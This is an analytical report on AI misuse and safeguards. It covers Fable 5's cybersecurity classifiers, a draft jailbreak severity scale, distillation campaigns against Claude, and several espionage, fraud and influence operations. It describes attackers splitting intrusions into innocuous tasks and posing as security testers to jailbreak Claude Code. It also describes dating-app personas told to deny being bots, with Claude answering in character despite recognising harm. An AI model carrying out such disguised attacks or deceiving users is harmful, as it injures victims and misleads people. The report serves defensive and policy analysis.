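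This protection burdens people whose honest requests fall in the band between 50 and 80. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch and expected users to find it frustrating. In early July, it published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, moving stolen data | Block |
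| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

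A request to fix some code could belong in any of the last three rows, depending on whether the code contains a simple flaw, one that other models could find, or one that only Fable 5 could find. The classifier may not be able to place the request in the right row until the model has found the flaw.

While the model was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Moussouris was therefore wrong that the behaviour couldn't be fixed, at least for this exact technique. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on, or how well the classifier works when someone rewords the request.

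Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's later *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI also independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post doesn't make that claim.

Moussouris was right about the update's drawback. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. As before, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could reproduce both the flaws and the exploit in Amazon's report. The update therefore does little to keep those results from anyone. It helps by withholding Fable 5's extra ability from someone who tries the same technique on harder code, which is the danger that is hardest to judge from the public evidence.

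In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. The Resilient Cyber article gives a small example of the problem. Its writer was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks when the classifier moved him to Opus 4.8.

This complaint could be valid even though Anthropic reported at launch that under 5% of sessions fall back to the older model. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* points out that security teams aren't typical users, and mentions a researcher at SANS, a security training institute, whose ordinary defensive work Fable 5 kept rerouting. Security staff, like the pharmacists in the earlier example, could have many requests rerouted without raising the overall rate much. Judging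 whether the July update was a good tradeoff would require the fallback rate for security teams before and after it.

### A scale from 0 to 4

Anthropic is developing its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale is meant to give vendors and governments a common way to describe a new finding. Its levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Grading starts with scoring the finding on four axes.

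| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The model does expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
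| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak might help only novice hackers but take an expert at prompting to use, or it might help even expert hackers and take little prompting skill.

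If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the finding CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level.

Adding scores can rank a less worrying jailbreak above a more worrying one. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A public jailbreak that gives beginners slight help with many kinds of attack might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret jailbreak that greatly helps experts with one kind of attack might score 4 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 7, though a government would probably worry more about the second.

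Assessors can correct for this by raising the level, but they can't lower it below the calculated one. They may raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if it becomes much worse in combination with another open finding. The rule is sensible because a vendor grading its own product has an interest in a low grade. But it's also easy to get around, since the vendor can score the axes leniently, and a zero on the first axis determines the level by itself.

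Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used logging tool. Anthropic assumes for the example that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have provided a large gain and received a correspondingly serious grade. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would provide no gain, because every scanner detects the flaw, and would be graded CJS-0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two more of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a database attack that common tutorials already teach is CJS-0.

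A grade therefore needs a date, and vendors will have to redo old grades as tools improve. If one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models become less serious on this scale, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The scale fairly describes the extra harm each jailbreak does, but it also gives every vendor a reason to point at the others, much as Anthropic did in June.

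The scale wouldn't have ended the argument about Fable 5, because the two sides could have used it and still reached scores near opposite ends. On Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain was zero and the finding was CJS-0. An official who suspected that "fix this code" would also work on flaws that only Fable 5 could find would score the gain much higher. He would also give high scores for ease, because the prompt is three words long, and for discoverability, because the press had printed it. The two sides disagreed about whether the prompt would work on such flaws, which somebody could have tested.

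The Resilient Cyber article also objects that the companies whose models are being graded are writing the scale, and that the scale ignores where the model is running. The same jailbreak does far less harm in a customer service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems.

The second objection comes from long experience with CVSS, the 0-to-10 score for software flaws that Anthropic used as the model for its proposal. The article cites research that found choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, because the score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS. The author would like an independent body such as OWASP to take over jailbreak grading. OWASP is developing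 a broader scoring system called AIVSS. He is a founding member of that project, so he isn't neutral, but Anthropic is also represented among its founders.

CNAS proposes four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. All but depth largely overlap with Anthropic's. Depth is a useful addition because it measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an agent's extended work, and real attacks often need the last of these.

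Anthropic still calls its scale an early draft. Its later system card for Mythos 5.1, from Anthropic, links to the July version.

### Who has to act, and how fast?

Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It hasn't set a timetable for lower severity levels. A new team will monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, so someone should read each report sooner.

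Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The March phishing trick might not qualify, because Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or other hacking. The company handles some of the other fraud and scams with separate classifiers.

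Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns, and to let it test the safeguards Anthropic builds in response. The company will also join the vulnerability clearinghouse created by an executive order of 2 June. Moussouris describes the clearinghouse's main job as coordinating the search for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, checking the findings and deciding what to repair first. Assessing a jailbreak report takes different expertise, because the receiving agency has to work out what the jailbroken model will do.

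CNAS therefore wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent intake process for jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each attack and its variants, try it on models from across the industry, grade its severity, inform the rest of the government and authorise public disclosure. They would also meet vendors every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The response would depend on the grade, and could be a patch, a wider correction to the safeguards, identity checks or, for the most serious jailbreaks, an end to public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their own security.

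These tests would have been useful in June. Anthropic tested the technique on other companies' models itself, but officials would have had more reason to trust the result if it had come from CAISI. Testing variants on harder code could have answered the question that the Amazon report left open. Anthropic had already compared some public models by the evening of the order, so a basic version of this work needn't take weeks. The government could still have restricted Fable 5 in the meantime, knowing what evidence it was waiting for.

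CNAS's proposal would improve the government's evidence but wouldn't settle what powers the government should have. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and that the June order didn't meet that standard. Senator Mark Warner made much the same criticism to CyberScoop and asked Congress to write a framework for testing and approving advanced models.

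Existing reporting laws don't fill this gap, because they mostly apply after harm has occurred. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have come about, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

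The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Amazon's researchers had found a way past a filter, and nobody is known to have been hurt, so their report would probably not have triggered a deadline in either place.

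## What happens after the accounts are banned? The distillation campaigns

Amazon reportedly told Anthropic about its jailbreak before anyone else. A company secretly copying Claude has no reason to report itself, and it can buy more accounts if Anthropic bans the ones it has. Illicit distillation is the best-measured kind of campaign, so it is a useful case for studying what operators do after a ban.

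AI companies also distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A company copying a rival's model particularly wants its reasoning traces, the working the model writes out before it answers. Training on these traces teaches the copy how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is, so vendors usually hide part of them.

### How large are the campaigns?

Anthropic published its first count on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributed over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

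The second count covered only Alibaba. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June in a 10 June letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reported that Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on its models.

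In September Anthropic named seven companies and gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

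The last column shows each total divided by the length of its period. The periods differ, so the totals are a poor guide to who copied fastest. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

The two Alibaba figures overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so they can't be added together. If the exchanges in the June letter were spread evenly over its 45 days, about 23 million of them fell in the overlap. That leaves 128 million for the remaining 56 days, or 2.3 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the letter. Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, so Alibaba would have had to work fairly close to its peak for eight weeks, starting just before Anthropic complained to the Senate. Anthropic may also have traced some of the earlier traffic to Alibaba only after the June letter. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

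The account numbers are also hard to compare. In September Anthropic described one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, a second pool whose size it didn't give, and more than 3,500 accounts in use at the peak. The June figure of 25,000 may include every account that Alibaba used over six weeks, many of them banned and replaced.

The totals in the table add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February figure. These totals aren't enough to tell how much distillation grew, because Anthropic didn't say how long the first three companies took to send their 16 million exchanges, and it had improved its detection by September. But they do show that exposing the practice in February didn't end it. Moonshot and DeepSeek appear in both reports, with much larger totals in the second.

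### How good is the evidence against each company?

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence" using network addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. Some of this evidence sounds strong. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that the timing of MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own systems. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records.

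Other American companies have made similar accusations with less detail. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* says that Google reported an increase in distillation attacks in the last quarter of 2025 but named no one, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American work. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered a White House memo on the subject in April.

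The most detailed government account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies name six companies, including five of the seven that Anthropic named, and say they copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. This supports Anthropic's account, though the agencies may have relied partly on the vendors' data.

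Some details in the advisory are hard to accept as written. It says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. Its list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and use. The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but the only distillation case involving Fable that Anthropic mentions is an attempt by Zhipu.

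A more important problem is that several companies can use the same accounts. Anthropic found that some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Unless Anthropic separated these requests perfectly, one company's total includes exchanges that belong to another. The activity can also be innocent. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry group, describes the common methods, such as asking a model to grade another model's answers, and notes that people also use every one of them for harmless purposes.

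Anthropic also stands to gain from these accusations, because it wants the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. In February it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for those restrictions. Still, several companies and agencies have independently said that copying is happening on a large scale, and they are unlikely to all be wrong, though the totals for each company are much less certain.

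### Who sells the accounts?

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so anyone there who wants it has to use a proxy service, which Chinese customers call a "transfer station". The operators open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, or use stolen API keys. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers.

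Many of those other customers have ordinary reasons for being there. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for shadow APIs, which are services that resell access to well-known models without official approval or a documented source. Among papers accepted at two research conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. They then searched other public code for the same web addresses and found 17 services used in 187 papers, most of them written at institutions in places such as China where vendors restrict access.

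Anonymous individuals run 15 of the 17 services. Four had closed by the end of the study, though it isn't clear whether vendors' bans contributed. Eleven were built on free software for pooling and reselling model access, so a banned seller doesn't need to write a new system to start again.

Buyers don't always get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 connections from three shadow services, which sold each connection as access to a particular model. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when the researchers used it directly and about 37% through the shadow services. This is bad for honest researchers and also a risk for distillers, who could pay for Claude's answers but receive a weaker model's and train on its mistakes.

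Free accounts supply a similar market. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 public software projects that turn free access to AI products into an API for other programs. One turns the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer service chatbot into a coding assistant. The projects draw on 64 services, and about 19% of the routes they use can choose or switch between accounts. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's chatbots are among the most common sources, so Chinese vendors have this problem too.

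Hou and colleagues found that 93% of the projects dated from 2026. That suggests rapid growth, although older projects may have disappeared before the search began. They counted projects, not traffic, and left out paid accounts and developer APIs, which large distillers mostly need. The study is therefore better evidence of how easily people can find access-sharing software than of how much copying occurs.

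Some resellers also keep their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on conversations bought from resellers. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic believes MiniMax did this to collect the models' answers. A company that buys old conversations may never need its own account, so the vendor may be able to ban only the reseller's accounts.

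Moonshot went further and, according to Anthropic, secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as coming from its model Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it sent almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts. If the requests were evenly distributed, each account sent about 39 a week, close to the 33 in Khilar's simulated campaign. Neither the volume per account nor the questions, which came from real customers, would have stood out.

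### How else can a vendor make copying harder?

In its February post, Anthropic wrote that when it bans accounts one at a time, a new account replaces each one. By September it was trying to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so it could act against them all together. This takes longer, and the accounts can keep collecting answers during the investigation. It also requires linking accounts as described earlier, which risks including honest customers. But removing a whole group at least forces the operator to find many replacements at once.

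Anthropic has also built classifiers to detect attempts to collect Claude's answers as training data, and strengthened them when it launched Fable 5. When it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. A classifier can act on a new account before anyone has linked it to others, which helps when banned accounts are easy to replace. Classifiers work best on requests for Claude's reasoning, because those look different from most customers' questions, and are less useful when the operator wants ordinary answers to programming problems. Anthropic doesn't publish the classifiers' error rates, so it is hard to tell how often they block legitimate users, such as teachers asking for worked solutions.

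Identity checks make banned accounts harder to replace. In February Anthropic tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudsters used most. It can now also ask for identification when an account shows signs of reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble. But if the operator is using a stolen key, the account belongs to a real company that would pass the check. The vendor then has to tell that company and replace the key.

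The remaining option is to make the answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version. Fable 5.1 also prevents new API accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation on which Claude's reasoning was based. These measures work even against accounts that the vendor has never suspected. The drawback is that honest developers see less of how Claude reached an answer and have less freedom to edit a conversation.

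The American agencies recommend going further with suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security's summary of the advisory, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a vendor can limit how deeply the model reasons for these users, vary its answers and writing style, or send them to a weaker model without telling them. An operator who doesn't know anything has changed has no reason to open new accounts, and may waste money training on poor data.

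False positives are a serious problem when a vendor secretly gives worse answers. An honest team running a mathematics test, like the one that set off Khilar's monitor, would conclude that the model was bad at mathematics and perhaps buy another. Unlike a banned customer, the team couldn't appeal, because it wouldn't know its answers had been changed. The agencies reserve some of their advice for confirmed cases, and secretly changing answers is much easier to defend in those cases than on suspicion alone.

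### What does a ban cost the operator?

When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second, presumably having prepared for this. The ban also couldn't recover the answers Alibaba had already collected, and a distiller can train on such answers indefinitely. By contrast, a vendor that blocks the March phishing trick stops most of the future harm.

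A ban can still make copying more expensive, and the added cost depends largely on how soon the ban comes. Suppose a replacement account costs the operator $20, including the card and the false identity. At Alibaba's peak, each account sent about 850 requests a day. The table shows what the accounts alone would cost for 151 million exchanges at that rate.

| Average time before a ban | Exchanges per account | Account cost per 1,000 exchanges | Account cost for 151 million |
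|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 8,500 | $2.35 | $355,000 |
| 1 day | 850 | $23.50 | $3.6 million |
| 1 hour | 35 | $565 | $85 million |

The $20 account price is made up, and the table leaves out what the operator pays to use the model. But at any account price, banning accounts ten times sooner makes them ten times as expensive per answer. A large company could easily afford the cost in the first row. At the cost in the last row, it might do more of its own research, but a vendor that bans accounts within an hour has very little evidence to go on and will ban more honest customers.

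The operator can respond by using each account less. Based on the figures in the June letter, Alibaba's exchanges averaged only about 26 per account per day, if all the accounts were active throughout the campaign. Accounts used this lightly take longer to detect, but the operator needs far more of them. Identity checks are therefore useful alongside bans, because they raise the price of every account.

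A provider may also have reason to delay a ban. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and watched how the company worked. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An immediate ban would have kept some answers from MiniMax, but Anthropic would have learned less about what MiniMax wanted and how quickly it could adapt.

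Other operators return just as quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the networks it relied on. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. Anthropic learned more about the platform from the operator's return, but was still banning related accounts when it published its report in September.

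Zhipu changed its target instead. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, it tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but eventually gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Its employees switched to another American company's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, because they judged that both had weaker safeguards. They mostly copied the other company's model and used Opus to grade its answers.

This is good evidence that Fable's safeguards worked, at least against Zhipu. The benefit to the industry as a whole is less clear, because Zhipu still found a model to copy. Zhipu may have learned less from the less protected models, or paid more, but Anthropic doesn't say. The case also shows that vendors need to protect older models for as long as they sell them.

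### What can vendors tell each other?

Anthropic could see that Zhipu was turning to a competitor. An early warning might have helped that competitor recognise the campaign before it collected much data, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it gave one.

The main channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they signed a voluntary agreement to share information. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and dangerous capabilities. Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security purposes, such as improving detection.

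The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that exchanging security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks has helped members improve their defences. It doesn't say how quickly members share warnings, which matters when an operator can change targets in a day. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun using the forum to detect distillation too.

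The forum doesn't include every company that needs the warnings. xAI isn't a member, although the American agencies list its Grok models among those copied. Many of the services that pass requests to several vendors' models aren't members either. The agencies want model vendors, cloud companies and these services to compare their records, because each may see only a small part of a campaign. The forum plans to try sharing information with AI companies that aren't members.

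Evidence of distillation is harder to share than a jailbreak, which is a piece of text that usually reveals little about the vendor's business. The evidence of distillation is mostly in customer records, including who paid, what they bought and how heavily they used it. Competitors who exchange these records risk breaking competition law, because the information could help them coordinate prices.

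FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, explains the problem using 2014 guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce American competition law. The agencies said that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break that law, but they made an exception for information that could reveal important business details or affect prices. Under this guidance, sharing a list of suspicious network addresses is probably safe, but sharing a table of how much each suspected customer spends may not be.

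The companies have asked for clearer rules. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, notes that in April the companies were still unsure what they could legally share about distillation. Meserole, the forum's director, told Congress in June that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about both competition law and export controls (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). The wider rules on cooperation between competitors are also unsettled. The Justice Department has acknowledged that the 2024 withdrawal of its earlier guidelines left industry without guidance, and it has asked for comments on subjects including data sharing.

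Federal guidance might not be enough. According to the legal alert *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, a group of state attorneys general also wants clearer advice on sharing information, but opposes rules that would make particular kinds of sharing automatically legal. They would rather judge each arrangement as a whole. That makes it easier to catch companies that use security as an excuse to fix prices, but harder for a vendor's lawyers to approve a warning quickly.

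Privacy also limits what vendors can share, because the conversations in a distillation campaign may belong to people who know nothing about it. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data in the requests that Xiaomi replayed from its own users. Sending those conversations to five other vendors would expose the same people again. Vendors can often avoid this by sharing network addresses and descriptions of the pattern instead of the conversations, but the recipients then have less evidence for checking the accusation.

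Vendors need some way to check a shared warning, because it can spread a mistake. If other vendors had automatically copied the 42,000 bans that Anthropic later reversed, some of those customers could have lost access to every major model at once, and winning an appeal at Anthropic would have restored only their access to Claude. It would be safer for each vendor to treat another's warning as a reason to investigate, and for the vendor that issued the warning to send a correction as soon as it reverses a ban.

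## How quickly have vendors caught hacking, fraud and propaganda operations?

Attackers distilling a model have to send millions of requests, so the vendor can at least estimate how much they took. Hackers, fraudsters and propagandists need far fewer requests, and most of the harm falls on people who don't use the product, so a vendor that catches them late may never learn how much harm the delay allowed.

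The table covers eight operations that became public in 2025 and 2026. The first comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and the next three from Anthropic's September 2026 report. OpenAI announced the fifth, the Burke Institute case, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and the next two on 8 October, in a report summarised in CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The last case involves Cursor, a coding assistant owned by SpaceX. Fortune (2026) described it, citing a Reuters report on data from the security firm Gambit Security. Cells are blank where these sources don't give a date or cause.

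| Operation | Vendor | Earliest dated abuse | Detected | Banned | What raised the alarm | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state espionage | Anthropic | | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | How long the attack went on | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| 70 fake news sites | Anthropic | | 11 September 2025 | | Near-identical articles within three minutes | At least 8,913 articles, few real readers |
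| Stolen API key | Anthropic | | | | | About three weeks of attacks, including a breach at a French retail chain |
| Dating apps | Anthropic | April 2026 | | | | At least 25,000 people talked to AI personas |
| Burke Institute | OpenAI | | | By 25 August 2026 | AI-generated social media posts | Few views for most posts |
| Bogus Bylines | OpenAI | July 2025 | | By 8 October 2026 | | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
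| Dark Clark | OpenAI | | | By 8 October 2026 | | Probably drew public comment from politicians in several countries |
| Company break-ins | Cursor | 2026 | | | | Seven companies hacked |

No row has both a start date and a detection date, so we can't calculate how long detection took for any of the eight operations. The few start dates are also uncertain. April 2026 is when Anthropic counted the dating network's conversations over two weeks, and the apps were presumably running before that. July 2025 is the date of the earliest article OpenAI found from Bogus Bylines, an Iranian operation that pitched stories to real news outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. The latest article is from October 2026, the month of the announcement. If the operators used ChatGPT from the start, they may have had access for as long as 15 months.

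The fake news network has a detection date, 11 September 2025, but no ban date. Anthropic says its September report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, which suggests that at least eleven weeks passed between detection and the ban. The gap could be shorter if 11 September is only the day the articles appeared and Anthropic noticed them later. Anthropic says it stopped the network early, meaning before the sites had built a real audience.

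Some of the missing details have good explanations. A vendor may have deleted the records that would show the first abuse, and explaining exactly how it detected an operation could help the next operator avoid detection. It's harder to see why a vendor would need to keep the date of a ban secret. The press accounts of OpenAI's October report may also leave out dates that OpenAI gave.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

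Anthropic attributes this campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The hackers built software that divided each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave the jobs to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences.

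Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and getting into the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the plan and approving it. Stealing and sorting a database took Claude another two to six hours. People still had to check its results, because some of the passwords it reported finding didn't work.

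The role-play let the hackers launch the campaign before its sustained activity triggered detection. At the campaign's peak, Claude carried out several operations a second, which no human hacker could do. But legitimate companies also run automated agents at this speed, so speed alone would be weak evidence of an attack.

After detecting the campaign, Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims. That is quick for an investigation of this size, but an attack can get into a network in an afternoon, and Anthropic doesn't say how many intrusions took place during those ten days. There are signs that the hackers had passed their access to other teams. Banning a Claude account doesn't remove that access, so the warnings to victims may have mattered more than the bans.

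### Three weeks on somebody else's key

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used their stolen key to break into the French retailer, probe an identity service and continue attacking a non-profit they had already breached. Three weeks is a long time for these hackers, one of whom, in another break-in, went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

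Even so, we can't treat the three weeks as Anthropic's detection time, because Anthropic doesn't say what ended the use of the key. Its own systems may have caught the misuse, the customer may have noticed an unusual bill and cancelled the key, or the attackers may have stopped using it on their own.

A French-speaking political hacker lasted even longer, running a campaign for a month in spring 2026 entirely on stolen keys. The hacker wrote a program that searched public software packages for exposed keys, tested them and switched between the ones that worked. This mixed the hacker's requests in with those of the keys' real owners. The hacker got into the internal systems of at least 14 of the campaign's 42 targets, which included European political parties, news outlets and think tanks.

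### A dating network that looked like role-play

A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, but Claude ran about three quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas. They talked to 25,000 people in conversations totaling 2.36 million messages, or about 94 per person. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and paid for more with coins bought in the app.

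The remaining profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for messages, video calls and social media follows. A user who suspected a bot could ask one of these people for a video call and see a human face. The automated personas were instructed to deflect requests for video calls and never to admit they were bots.

A monitor reading one of these conversations would have seen flirtatious role-play, which an honest companion app also produces. The studio defrauded users through what it told them and how it charged them, and neither appeared in the conversation. In a few cases Claude recognised harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but still answered in character.

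Looking at more of the traffic would have shown that one business was behind thousands of personas, because they all followed the same fixed stages of courtship. But an honest companion app could look the same, so someone had to look at the apps to learn that users thought they were talking to people. The studio had made this difficult by adding screens that appeared only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app. It also used other companies' models to suggest replies for the paid workers and to make profile pictures, so no AI vendor saw the whole operation.

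Anthropic doesn't say how it found the fraud. Most of the accounts came through Chinese proxy services, and Anthropic says its general measures against account abuse often catch accounts like these. It may have banned some of them for using a proxy before it knew about the dating apps. Those bans would have protected users only by chance, and the studio could have replaced the accounts without anyone investigating further.

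### Dark Clark and the problem of measuring harm

In October 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts behind an operation it called Dark Clark. The name refers to "Mia Clark", an invented person who fronted a research organisation called the Social Research Center, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. Much of the operation's content attacked Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some concerned domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

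The centre operated publicly and employed local people who interviewed experts and wrote original reports, apparently without knowing who was behind the centre. Software that looks for AI-generated text would probably have missed their work. But the operators also used ChatGPT to write internal progress reports that mentioned the centre, which allowed OpenAI to connect it to a group of accounts in Russia.

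OpenAI gave the operation five out of six on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to measure how far an influence operation spreads. An operation confined to one community on one platform scores one. This was OpenAI's first five, and no score in Anthropic's September report is higher than four. The score reflects evidence that politicians in several countries had commented publicly. It doesn't show whether the operation changed anyone's mind or how much ChatGPT added to the local staff's work.

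The operators' own reports are little help in judging the harm, because the operators claimed credit for activity that wasn't theirs and asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could pretend to have caused. OpenAI couldn't confirm all their claims, which included attempts to spread fake "leaked" recordings in Bolivia. According to CNA, OpenAI also didn't disclose how many accounts it had banned or who was ultimately behind them.

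### What gave the operations away

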